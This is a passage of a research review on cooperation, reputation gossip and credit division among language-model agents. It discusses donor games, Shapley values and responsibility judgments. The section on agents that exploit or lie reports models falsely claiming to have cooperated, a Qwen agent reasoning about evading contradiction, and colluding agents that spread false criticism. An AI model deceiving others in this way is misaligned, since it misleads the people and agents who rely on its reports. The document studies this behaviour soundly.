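| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | about 51% |
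| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | about 75% |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | about 96% |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | about 24% |

P stays in good standing under simple standing and stern judging. Under shunning, P loses its standing whatever it does, because it happened to meet F.

The last column comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* by Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025). They simulated 100 players who could always help, never help, or help only those in good standing, and who tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, and all players held the same opinion of each player.

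Stern judging loses its advantage when opinions are private. If D thinks well of F, D sees P's refusal to help F as mistreatment of a good agent and lowers its opinion of P. Agents who know F better disagree with D about P, and these disagreements lead to more. In the simulations with private opinions, a rule close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount.

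### How language models judge past acts

Pires and colleagues derived these rules from language models' judgments. They gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to judge the donor good or bad.

All the models except Llama 2 7B generally judged it good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one. Most also judged it good to help a bad recipient. Their judgments differed on refusing a bad recipient, so most models fell somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Within most model families, the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

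When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. That instruction backfires where reputations are public, because image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing in the simulation.

The trend towards more discriminating judgement may not have continued. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player public goods game, fifty times for each situation. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. But the two studies differ in more than the models, because Wei and colleagues used neutral labels for the actions, whereas the earlier descriptions were about named people who needed money or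 food.

Both models were more willing to approve of holding back when given background on how reputation sustains cooperation, but mostly when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved less than half the time. Wei and colleagues consider this too forgiving, because in their theoretical model a good player must hold back if even one other player is bad, or free-riders can spread. But holding back in a three-player game also hurts the innocent third player, so the models' reluctance doesn't necessarily mean they misunderstood the situation.

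### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents no judging rule, to see whether one would emerge over generations of play. Their December 2024 study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

Each generation consisted of twelve copies of one model. Before play, every agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. The agents played twelve rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor saw what share of resources the recipient had given away in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that turn had given in the turn before, and so on for up to three links. The six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote modified versions of the strategies, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Each run lasted ten generations,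 and each model had five runs.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average resources at the end of a generation. This average ranges from 10 units, the starting amount, if nobody ever gives, to 30,720 if every donor gives everything, because donations double and the gains compound. The compounding also exaggerates differences in generosity. The rules imply an average of about 390 units if every donor gives half and about 5,400 if every donor gives 80%.

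Only Claude's societies grew more cooperative on average. Vallinder and Hughes chart individual runs on scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average donation rose 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, but fell 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Three of Claude's five runs achieved high cooperation and two did not. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then crashed, while all five GPT-4o runs declined. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the two failed Claude runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection. The figures fit this explanation, but five runs are weak evidence, because even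 if initial generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have the two lowest figures by chance one time in ten.

Their design also cannot show that selection caused the rise. New agents rewrite the survivors' strategies, so donations would rise even without selection if the model tended to make strategies more generous with each rewrite. In the best runs, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection.

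Did the agents learn to excuse a justified refusal? Vallinder and Hughes chose the three-link record because it is the least information that would allow it. When they cut the record to one link, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's vanished, so the extra links mattered. But the strategies they print use those links in the wrong direction. One tenth-generation Claude agent gave a weighted average of the three past donations (76% weight on the recipient's, 19% on its partner's and 5% on the third) plus 19 percentage points, with some small adjustments. Take a recipient who gave 30% in its last turn, and suppose the third agent in the chain gave 50%:

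- If the recipient's partner had been generous and given 80%, the donor gives about 60%.
- If the partner had given nothing, the donor gives about 44%.

The recipient gets less if it was stingy with a free-rider than if it was stingy with a generous agent. The other two tenth-generation Claude strategies in the paper also average the chain this way. These agents reward generosity, but their rule treats P even worse than image scoring does.

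### Costly punishment

In a further experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's average final resources rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain its gain. The threat of punishment may have been enough, the longer prompt may have changed the strategies, or the punishment runs may have started with more generous agents. Vallinder and Hughes report that the runs still varied widely.

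Their ranking of the models is also not a guide to current ones. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which used a different selection rule, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in three group dilemmas. When agents copied whoever earned most, large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three dilemmas.

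### Gossip in place of a public record

Vallinder and Hughes's program supplied an accurate record of past donations. Agents that work for different owners may have no such record and must rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) studies this case. In its donation game, a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5, and only those two agents see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a public message about it.

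The recipient must pick one of five tones for its message: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. The prompt describes praise as expressing gratitude and criticism as a harsh negative evaluation. Each agent has two modules that call the same language model. The gossip module writes the messages, and the action module reads the public messages and the agent's own past experience, then decides whether to donate. The prompt tells every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to maximise its own discounted payoff.

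In theory, gossip can support cooperation here under the same kind of condition as before. Roles alternate, so an agent that always cooperates among cooperators pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again, and so on. With each round worth γ times the one before, that comes to

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that defects gets a bad reputation and earns nothing from then on. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 with these payoffs. Without gossip, or with a known last round, a self-interested agent should always defect.

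Zhu and colleagues ran eight models five times each with γ at 0.99. Each run had nine agents, and every agent was the donor four times. The percentages are the share of donors who cooperated:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Agreed 0/1 signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% |
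| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and most models never cooperated without it. GPT-4o Mini seems to cooperate for reasons other than the value of future rounds, since it cooperated almost as often when the game had a known last round. It also cooperated every time when Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold. DeepSeek in thinking mode cooperated 0%, 80% and 100% of the time at γ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.5 it wrote that cooperation was worth about 2 points, which matches the formula. DeepSeek's results are better evidence that a model responds to the value of future rounds than those of Pal and colleagues, who never tested a value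 below their threshold.

Results in the other games were more mixed. In a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, gossip raised the cooperation rate of DeepSeek in thinking mode from 0% to 100%, but Llama reached only 17%. In a market where buyers reviewed sellers, sellers run by the same DeepSeek model went from offering high quality 11% of the time to 99%, while GPT-4o Mini's total earnings did not improve. In an investment game, Kimi agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

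To test whether the wording of the gossip mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1. When nobody had told the agents what the digits meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%, so knowing that recipients would post something was not enough to keep that model's cooperation high. Its cooperation rose to 99% once all the agents knew that 1 meant approval.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals cannot fully replace gossip, because four models cooperated less with the agreed signal than with messages. But those gaps of 13 to 33 percentage points are all within about 1.2 standard errors of zero, and the other four models cooperated at least as much with the signal. Judging by these numbers, most of the benefit comes from a report whose meaning everyone understands.

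### Agents that exploit or lie

Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip protects a group by adding an agent that always defected and posted nothing. The others cooperated with it less after 30 interactions than after 8, as complaints about it accumulated. In a harder test, they added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everybody else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders.

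Both tests show agents withdrawing help from free-riders, but neither shows whether agents reward others for helping. That would require testing whether they give more to an agent with a good reputation than to one they have heard nothing about.

Lying did far more damage when donors could report on themselves. Zhu and colleagues let donors post their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's. DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini kept cooperating and were honest at least 97% of the time. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for Llama, from 73% to 22% for Kimi and from 69% to zero for Qwen. Llama both cooperated and told the truth in 15% of rounds, which is consistent with it claiming to have cooperated every time. One Qwen agent reasoned that the recipient would contradict its false claim but that others might not know whom to believe.

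### Is gossip credit?

Credit here means a message that names a donor and praises it for its help. In the donation game, chat models acting as recipients praised about 98% of cooperative donors, and reasoning models praised about 99%. The two groups differed more in how they treated defectors, whom the reasoning models mostly criticised and the chat models mostly described in neutral terms.

All of this credit was prompted, however. The recipient had to post a message even if it would never have thought to thank its donor, and the list of tones put praise first and mentioned gratitude. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often agents give credit unasked.

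Praise also does not directly change anybody's payoff, and in the equilibrium Zhu and colleagues describe, a recipient earns the same whatever it says about the donor. The helper may gain a lot, since a good reputation can bring it 5 points each time it is a recipient. When agents explained their praise, they gave self-interested reasons, as the prompt had told them to. One o4-mini agent wrote that praising a donor would encourage donations from which it would later benefit. Because the recipient gives up no points by praising a donor, praise is weaker evidence of a disposition to repay than a transfer of even one point.

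Some of the credit was false even when no agents colluded. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recipient thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. A Qwen recipient announced that a donor had defected when it had given up some of its own payoff to help, and advised others to refuse to help that donor. Cooperation survived such errors in most of the main experiments. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises studies in which people in laboratory games also act on unreliable reports from third parties. But a helper can still lose its good reputation when cooperation in the group is high, and a study that counts only praise would miss that agent.

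In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had agents consider after each encounter how satisfied they were with the other agent, then decide whether to gossip about that agent. This comes closer to spontaneous credit because agents could keep quiet, but the credit was still prompted, since the prompt introduced the idea of gossiping. The agents shared more positive gossip than negative, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human habits. However, cooperation was common in these groups, so the agents may have had more good behaviour to report.

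## How much credit a helper is due

When a recipient praises a donor for cooperating, the praise leaves open how much the donor contributed and what the recipient should pay for it. "Credit" can mean any of four things:

- **Causal contribution** is the difference the helper's action made to the outcome, whatever anybody believes about it.
- **Judged responsibility** is how much of the outcome an observer attributes to the helper, for example on a scale from 0 to 10.
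- **Public acknowledgement** is a message that names the helper to others.
- **Payment** is a transfer of points or money to the helper.

An agent's understanding of how much a helper contributed can differ from what it says about the help and what it gives in return. Suppose agent P gives up 1 point to pull a lever, which lets agent W walk through a door and gain 10. W might work out that it would have earned nothing without P, tell the whole group so, and keep all 10 points. Another agent might split every gain equally out of habit, and so give P a reasonable amount without considering what P did. Researchers would classify only the first agent as grateful if they counted thank-you messages, and only the second if they counted transfers.

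Responsibility can also differ from contribution without anyone making a mistake. If P pulls as hard as it can on a lever that turns out to be disconnected, P contributes nothing, but many people would still give it some credit for trying.

### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

An agent's marginal contribution to a group is what the group earns with the agent minus what it earns without the agent. Leave-one-out measures each agent's marginal contribution to the full group by removing only that agent.

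The credit a helper is due depends on what would have happened without the help. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to an agent that would have cooperated even if the partner had defected. It is worth only 1 point to an agent that would have anticipated the defection and defected too, because that agent would still have earned 1 point.

The lever and door come from Escape Room, a game that Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Shapley-Coop* to introduce a method for dividing rewards between language-model agents. If neither agent acts, both get 0. Together they gain 10 − 1 = 9 points, and neither can gain anything alone. Leave-one-out therefore gives each agent 9 − 0 = 9 points of credit, a total of 18 for a gain of 9. The same double counting can occur among charities. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*,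 a forum post about effective altruism, warns that careless counterfactual reasoning can lead people to overcount or undercount their own contribution.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging marginal contributions over every order of joining. In Escape Room, whichever agent joins first adds 0 and the other adds 9, so P and W each average 4.5 over the two possible orders. P has already lost 1 point, so W must transfer 5.5 to bring P up to 4.5, which leaves W with 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

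For a group N of n agents, where v(C) is what a smaller group C can earn by itself, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

with the sum running over every group C that leaves out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C have joined before i does. The shares always add up to what the full group earns.

Any transfer between 1 and 10 points leaves both agents better off than if neither had acted, so cooperation does not require a transfer of exactly 5.5. That figure is a standard of fairness, and W might argue for a smaller transfer. W might also transfer nothing once it is through the door, which is a separate problem that a binding contract can solve.

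The payoff table in *Shapley-Coop* differs from its description of the game. In the table, both agents lose 1 point if both go to the door, so an agent whose partner goes there loses 1 point whether or not it pulls the lever. The Shapley value is still 4.5 each, because the agents' positions are symmetrical. But pulling the lever is no longer a sacrifice, so the game is a weaker test of whether an agent will give up points to help its partner.

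Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ most when one helper could have stood in for another. Suppose a third agent, S, could also have pulled the lever, though P is the one who did:

| | W (door) | P (pulled the lever) | S (spare) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

Leave-one-out gives P no credit, because S would have helped in its place, so P ends up a point down after doing the work. The Shapley value gives P some credit but gives S the same amount just for being available. Neither method matches the ordinary idea that W owes its thanks to the agent that pulled the lever.

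Redundancy of this kind also occurs in working systems. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, built teams of language-model agents for planning, office work, research and programming, then reran the tasks with agents missing. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing once the first was present. Leave-one-out scored most agents in these tasks near zero, and its rankings correlated with those of the Shapley value at only 0.10 to 0.50. Averaged over all the tasks, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers intervened on the agents. Methods that test many smaller groups used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out.

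An agent can also hurt its team's performance. On the office tasks, the most beneficial removal of a single agent raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. Being on a successful team is therefore poor evidence that an agent helped it.

### How Shapley-Coop divides rewards

In *Shapley-Coop*, agents negotiate in a fixed format. An agent can announce an intended action, propose a transfer with a reason, or respond to a proposal by agreeing, disagreeing or making a counter-proposal, again with a reason.

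Two stages of prompted reasoning guide the negotiation. Before acting, each agent roughly estimates what the whole group could earn by cooperating. It then judges whether its own planned action would help or harm the others, without putting a number on the effect. The agent asks for payment if the action helps them and offers compensation if it harms them.

In the second stage, after the task, each agent adds up everyone's rewards, estimates how much lower the total would have been without it, and calculates its Shapley value using an external function. The agents then argue over the final division based on these values.

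The preprint's formula for the Shapley step is wrong. It averages over all the smaller groups, but for each one it uses the same quantity, the full group's reward with the agent minus the reward without it. Since the weights add up to 1, the formula reduces to leave-one-out. In Escape Room it gives each agent all 9 points. Hua and colleagues describe the step correctly in their slides for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, as an average of marginal contributions across all coalitions, so the error may be only in the notation. Escape Room would not reveal the error, since two agents who both claim 9 points would probably settle on an even split. But with a spare lever-puller, P would receive no payment, because the group would earn the same reward without it.

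The conference abstract of *Shapley-Coop* calls the reasoning "Shapley-inspired", which fits a method that relies on model estimates and bargaining.

### Results in Escape Room and Raid Battle

Hua and colleagues compared four set-ups in Escape Room, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. When the agents could not negotiate, they consistently failed to escape. With plain negotiation, in which they shared their actions and payoffs, they occasionally escaped. With the first reasoning stage added, the agents cooperated but often split the payoffs unfairly, because the first agent to reach an agreement could come out ahead. With both stages, they cooperated and their payoffs came close to 4.5 each.

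Raid Battle is a longer game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. A hero can attack with a fireball, heal the most injured hero, or taunt the boss so that it attacks only the taunter. If nobody taunts, the boss attacks the two weakest heroes. A fireball earns the hero 2 points, while healing or taunting earns 0.5, so a hero gives up 1.5 points each turn it spends helping. The team also earns a shared reward for winning, which is larger if fewer heroes die and the fight ends sooner.

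The preprint lists three figures per hero for each level of difficulty, apparently from three runs. Adding them up gives these totals:

| Boss's health | Team damage, plain negotiation | Team damage, full method | Taunts in three runs, plain | Taunts in three runs, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,224 to 1,602 | 2,052 to 2,104 | 1 | 17 |
| 2,500 | 1,256 to 2,194 | 2,525 to 2,603 | 2 | 21 |
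| 3,000 | 1,507 to 2,224 | 2,924 to 3,158 | 9 | 24 |

By these totals, teams using the full method killed the boss in eight of nine runs, and teams with plain negotiation never did. The plain-negotiation teams favoured attacking but did less damage overall. They rarely taunted, which Hua and colleagues say left them with more healing to do.

This is a large improvement, but payment may not have caused it. In the first reasoning stage, each agent is told to consider how its action affects the others, which could be enough to suggest taunting. The second stage begins after the fight, so it can affect play only if the agents expect it. An experiment that kept the first-stage questions but ruled out transfers would show how much the prospect of payment adds.

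Hua and colleagues also compared the share of the reward that each hero received with the share it was due. The partial method, which has only the first stage, tended to underpay helpers. The main taunter got 4.5 percentage points too little at the first level and 6.3 at the second, and the main healer got 3.7 too little at the third. The full method came closer, but an equal split, which requires no reasoning at all, is a useful comparison:

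| Average error in a hero's share (percentage points) | Partial method | Full method | 25% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Level 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The partial method did worse than an equal split at two of the three levels, and the full method was only slightly better than an equal split at the second level. The heroes' contributions were too similar for this to be a demanding test. In a separate comparison at level 3, more negotiation reduced the average error, which was 2.5 points after one round, 2.5 after two, and 0.5 after three.

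### Sharing credit in a simulated software company

ChatDev is a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer. Hua and colleagues had it build a body-mass-index calculator and a painting program, then compared each role's share of the reward with a benchmark based on that role's output. The benchmark counts lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes, and weights them using standard models of software costs. The weights are uncertain, so the benchmark gives a range for each role.

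For the calculator, three of the six roles received a share outside their range. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half the bug fixes, which put its range at 31 to 47%, but it received 25%. The technology officer also received 25%, for two decisions worth at most 12%. Shares for the painting program were closer, and the two roles that fell outside their ranges did so by less than 4 points.

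Hua and colleagues conclude that the method can allocate credit fairly in real-world tasks. The calculator results hardly support this, and that test included no comparison with plain negotiation or the partial method. The benchmark also measures how much each role produced rather than what the team would have lost without that role, which for the programmer might have been the whole program.

### Credit, blame and bonuses for lifting a box

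Language models use measured output in a similar way when they judge other people's teamwork. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's strength is the greatest force they can exert, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. Each contestant's force is their strength times their effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force at least equals the box's weight.

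For example, contestant A has a strength of 4 and makes a 100% effort, while B has a strength of 8 and makes a 50% effort. Both exert a force of 4. If the box weighs 7, they can only lift it together. If it weighs 4, either could have lifted it alone, so leave-one-out gives each zero and the Shapley value gives each half. Each measure gives A and B equal credit in both cases, although A tried twice as hard.

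Xiang and colleagues gave 55 such scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, always matching the contestants on strength, effort or force. They asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much credit or blame each contestant deserved and, in a second experiment, how large a bonus each should get. They then compared the answers with those people gave in earlier studies.

The models based their judgments mainly on force. They gave A and B about the same credit and bonus, whereas people gave A more of both. When two contestants made the same effort but one was stronger, all three models gave the stronger one more credit, while people gave the two equal credit.

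People also used slightly different rules for responsibility and payment, while the models used force for both. The bonuses people gave closely followed effort alone, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. The credit and blame they assigned also depended on whether a different effort by either contestant could have changed the result.

The difference is easy to miss in an overall comparison:

| Correlation with people's answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
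|---|---|---|---|
| Credit after success | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Blame after failure | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Bonus after success | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Bonus after failure | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Contestants who try harder often exert more force as well, so judges using different rules will give similar answers in many scenarios. GPT-4 could therefore score 0.90 for credit while using a different rule. Telling the rules apart requires scenarios with equal force or equal effort.

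A follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?*, extended the credit and blame questions to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force best explained the answers of seven, including all four Llama models. Larger models generally came closer to people's judgments of failures, but in most cases force still best explained their answers. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The models also judged strangers' work as outside observers, with exact figures for strength and effort, so neither study shows how an agent treats a helper that has raised the agent's payoff.

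The choice between force and effort matters in any game where helpers have unequal resources. An agent that gives away 5 of its 10 units gives the same amount as one that gives away 5 of its 100, but it gives up half of what it has. Vallinder and Hughes showed donors the share of its resources that each agent had given, which corresponds to effort. Donors might have rewarded different agents if they had seen the amounts instead.

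### Can a model predict what removing an agent would do?

To work out a helper's contribution, an agent usually has to imagine what would have happened without the help. This takes one subtraction in Escape Room, but models have done badly at it in longer tasks.

Lu, Huang and colleagues tested this in PlanCraft, a planning task based on the game Minecraft. They asked a language-model judge to estimate how a team would do without certain agents, then removed those agents and reran the task. They compared the estimates with the results for every possible subset of the team, under four ways of organising communication.

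The judges were wrong in 30 to 52% of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success when the smaller team failed. Judges that make this mistake give the missing agents too little credit, because they predict that the others would have succeeded without them.

The researchers measured overall accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Fourteen of the sixteen R² values, one for each of four judges on each of four types of team, were negative. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini on all four types of team, and standard techniques for improving a judge did not consistently help.

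Some judges could still roughly rank the teams. Where a central agent coordinated the others, GPT-5.4's estimates of how well teams would do were far too high (R² of −39.5), but they had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real results. Such estimates may be enough to identify an important helper, but not to decide how much credit it is due.

Even with perfect predictions, someone must decide what counts as a good result. Lu, Huang and colleagues also studied a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind one agent at a time. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but produced the largest gain on a test of medical ethics. The original model had helped with diagnosis but hindered performance on the ethics test, so a single number can't describe its contribution to both.

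### Do agents overrate their own share?

An agent that divides a reward with its helpers has an obvious reason to exaggerate its own part. The ChatDev negotiations over the painting program contain some bold claims:

| Role | Share it argued for | Final share | Output benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | up to 40% | 35% | 26 to 39% |
| Chief product officer | 25% | 20% | 6 to 16% |
| Chief executive | 20% at first | 5% | 4 to 10% |
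| Chief technology officer | 15% | 10% | 9 to 20% |

These four claims add up to 100%, leaving nothing for the counsellor or for the reviewer, who wanted nearly as much as the programmer. Three of the four exceed the benchmark, though the programmer's only barely. But asking for too much is a normal way to bargain. The chief executive soon dropped its demand and argued for larger shares for the programmer and reviewer, so its opening figure may be poor evidence of what it thought it had contributed.

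Private ratings would be better evidence. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected some in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* while training pairs of models to solve mathematics problems. One agent, the Thinker, writes reasoning that the other, the Solver, uses to produce an answer. In one of their two methods, each agent rates itself and its partner. An agent's score is a weighted average of its self-rating and its partner's rating of it. Each agent's weight is then its score divided by the sum of the two scores.

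Suppose the two ratings count equally and everyone gives 5 out of 10. Each agent then has a weight of 50%. If the Thinker raises its rating of itself to 9, its score becomes 7 against the Solver's 5, and its weight rises to 58%. If the Solver does the same, both score 7 and the weights return to 50%, so equal exaggeration cancels out.

Li and colleagues also limit what an agent can gain by exaggerating. Both agents receive a base reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, and the ratings adjust this by at most 0.2. A higher weight raises an agent's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong, so claiming more responsibility helps an agent only if the pair usually succeeds. The method can also subtract an agent's average weight over several attempts at the same problem, which cancels any constant tendency to claim too much.

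These safeguards make exaggeration less harmful but don't measure how common it is. The main results, accuracy scores after training, are mixed. With two copies of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 59.2% with self and peer ratings and 57.8% with a reward shared equally. On AMC23, another set of problems, it was 35.0% with the ratings and 42.5% with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can be noisy or exploitable.

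Their other method would supply the missing baseline, because it rewards the Thinker according to how much better the pair does than the Solver would alone. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, the pair solved 61.0% of MATH500. Accuracy fell to 56.4% when they removed the Thinker, so the Thinker's leave-one-out contribution was 4.6 percentage points. The Thinker produces no final answers by itself, so its Shapley value is half of that, or 2.3 of the 61 points.

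A Thinker that claimed half the credit for those results would be greatly overrating itself, even if the Solver agreed. Comparing an agent's self-rating only with its partner's rating would miss this, because both agents may be wrong in the same direction. A proper test would compare both ratings with the effect of removing the agent.

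## Spontaneous and prompted credit

When an agent is asked to rate its partner's contribution, even an accurate rating can't show whether the agent would have mentioned its partner without being asked. Credit is spontaneous only if the prompt neither asks for it nor suggests it, and a prompt can suggest it in several ways.

### Five degrees of prompting

Imagine four agents that play together for ten rounds. In each round an agent may give up 1 point so that another gains 3, and everyone sees a record of who helped whom. The experimenter can then say more or less about credit:

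| What the prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|
| No mention of credit | The agents have a message box and no advice on what to write |
| A listed option | "After each round you may send points to any agent" |
| A group goal | "Your group should earn as many points as possible" |
| A norm of repayment | "Agents who receive help should repay it" |
| A question about help | "Which agent raised your payoff in the last round?" |

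In a game with fixed moves, agents can't pay a helper unless the rules provide a way to do it. If the prompt never mentions credit, any credit will usually be a message, or a payment if agents have general tools such as a shared account. When the prompt says only that agents can send points, it doesn't connect sending points with help, so these payments can still count as spontaneous. Offering a chance to "reward" or "thank" another agent, however, suggests what the points are for.

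If credit rises when the experimenter lists the option, the agent may have been willing to repay all along without thinking of it, or it may have taken the mention as a hint to send something. The first explanation is more likely if the extra points go mainly to helpers. If agents that gave nothing receive just as many, the agent is probably just using the option because it was mentioned.

A rise in credit after the prompt states a group goal is harder to interpret. Sending a point from one agent to another leaves the group's total unchanged, so it serves the goal only if it encourages more help later. The agent may be using credit as an incentive, or mentioning a group may make it more generous to everyone. One way to check is to announce the last round, because an agent that still gives its helper a point then can't be doing it to get more help in that game.

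If credit rises when the prompt states a norm of repayment, the agent can apply the norm and will follow it. This is poor evidence of what the agent would do without the prompt. If credit stays low despite the stated norm, the agent is either ignoring it or failing to recognize that anyone has helped.

Asking an agent who helped it draws its attention to the helper but doesn't tell it to give anything, so the question tests only whether the agent recognises the help. Seeing whether it gives the helper points unprompted also tests its inclination to reciprocate, because the agent has to recognise the help, think of responding and give up points to do so.

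### The spontaneous credit rate

The spontaneous credit rate is

credits given ÷ occasions on which the agent received help and could give credit,

counted in episodes whose prompt neither asks for credit nor suggests it. Suppose an agent receives help in 12 of 15 rounds, has no points to send in 2 of those 12, and pays its helper in 3 of the other 10. Its rate is 3/10, or 30%. Dividing by all 15 rounds would give 20%, which would penalise the agent for rounds in which nobody helped it or it had nothing to send.

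Before counting, the experimenter has to decide whether a payment three rounds later counts and whether one large payment can cover several acts of help. Two agents helping in the same round count as two occasions. Messages and payments need separate rates, because an agent can send thanks without reducing its payoff. The experimenter also has to count help from the payoffs rather than from what the agent writes, or an agent that overlooks help will seem to have had fewer occasions to repay.

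The rate also needs two comparisons, as these invented results for three agents show. Each agent had 100 occasions with a helper and 100 rounds without one, and had three possible helpers to choose from when asked:

| Invented results | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right helper when asked | 35% | 98% | 98% |
| Paid the helper unasked | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Paid somebody in a round without help | 2% | 2% | 58% |

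Agents A and B have the same spontaneous credit rate for different reasons. A names the right helper about as often as it would by guessing, so it mostly can't identify whom to credit. B can identify its helper but usually keeps its points. C has by far the highest rate, but it gives points almost as often when nobody has helped it, so most of its giving isn't a response to help.

### When an agent doesn't notice the help

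Agent A's problem can start with a record that doesn't show who helped. An agent can also misread a complete record, as a recipient did in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments when it thanked a defector.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a more systematic failure. After each round of a public goods game, the agents saw everyone's contributions and could pay to punish others. Some punished the highest contributors at the first opportunity, before earlier rounds could have given them a reason to retaliate. A 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors instead. In the human experiment that the researchers copied, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among the agents, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. It is hard to tell whether the agents mistook generosity for an offence or picked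 out whoever stood out most. The program also had to convert free-text answers into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

An experimenter can test whether an agent noticed help by making two copies of the same history, letting the agent decide about payment in one and asking it which agent helped in the other. If the experimenter asks the question first in the same conversation, the agent decides about payment just after naming its helper, and the payment is no longer spontaneous. Because asking which agent helped implies that one did, the experimenter should allow the answer "nobody" and also ask the question after some rounds without help.

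### Prompts that give away the aim

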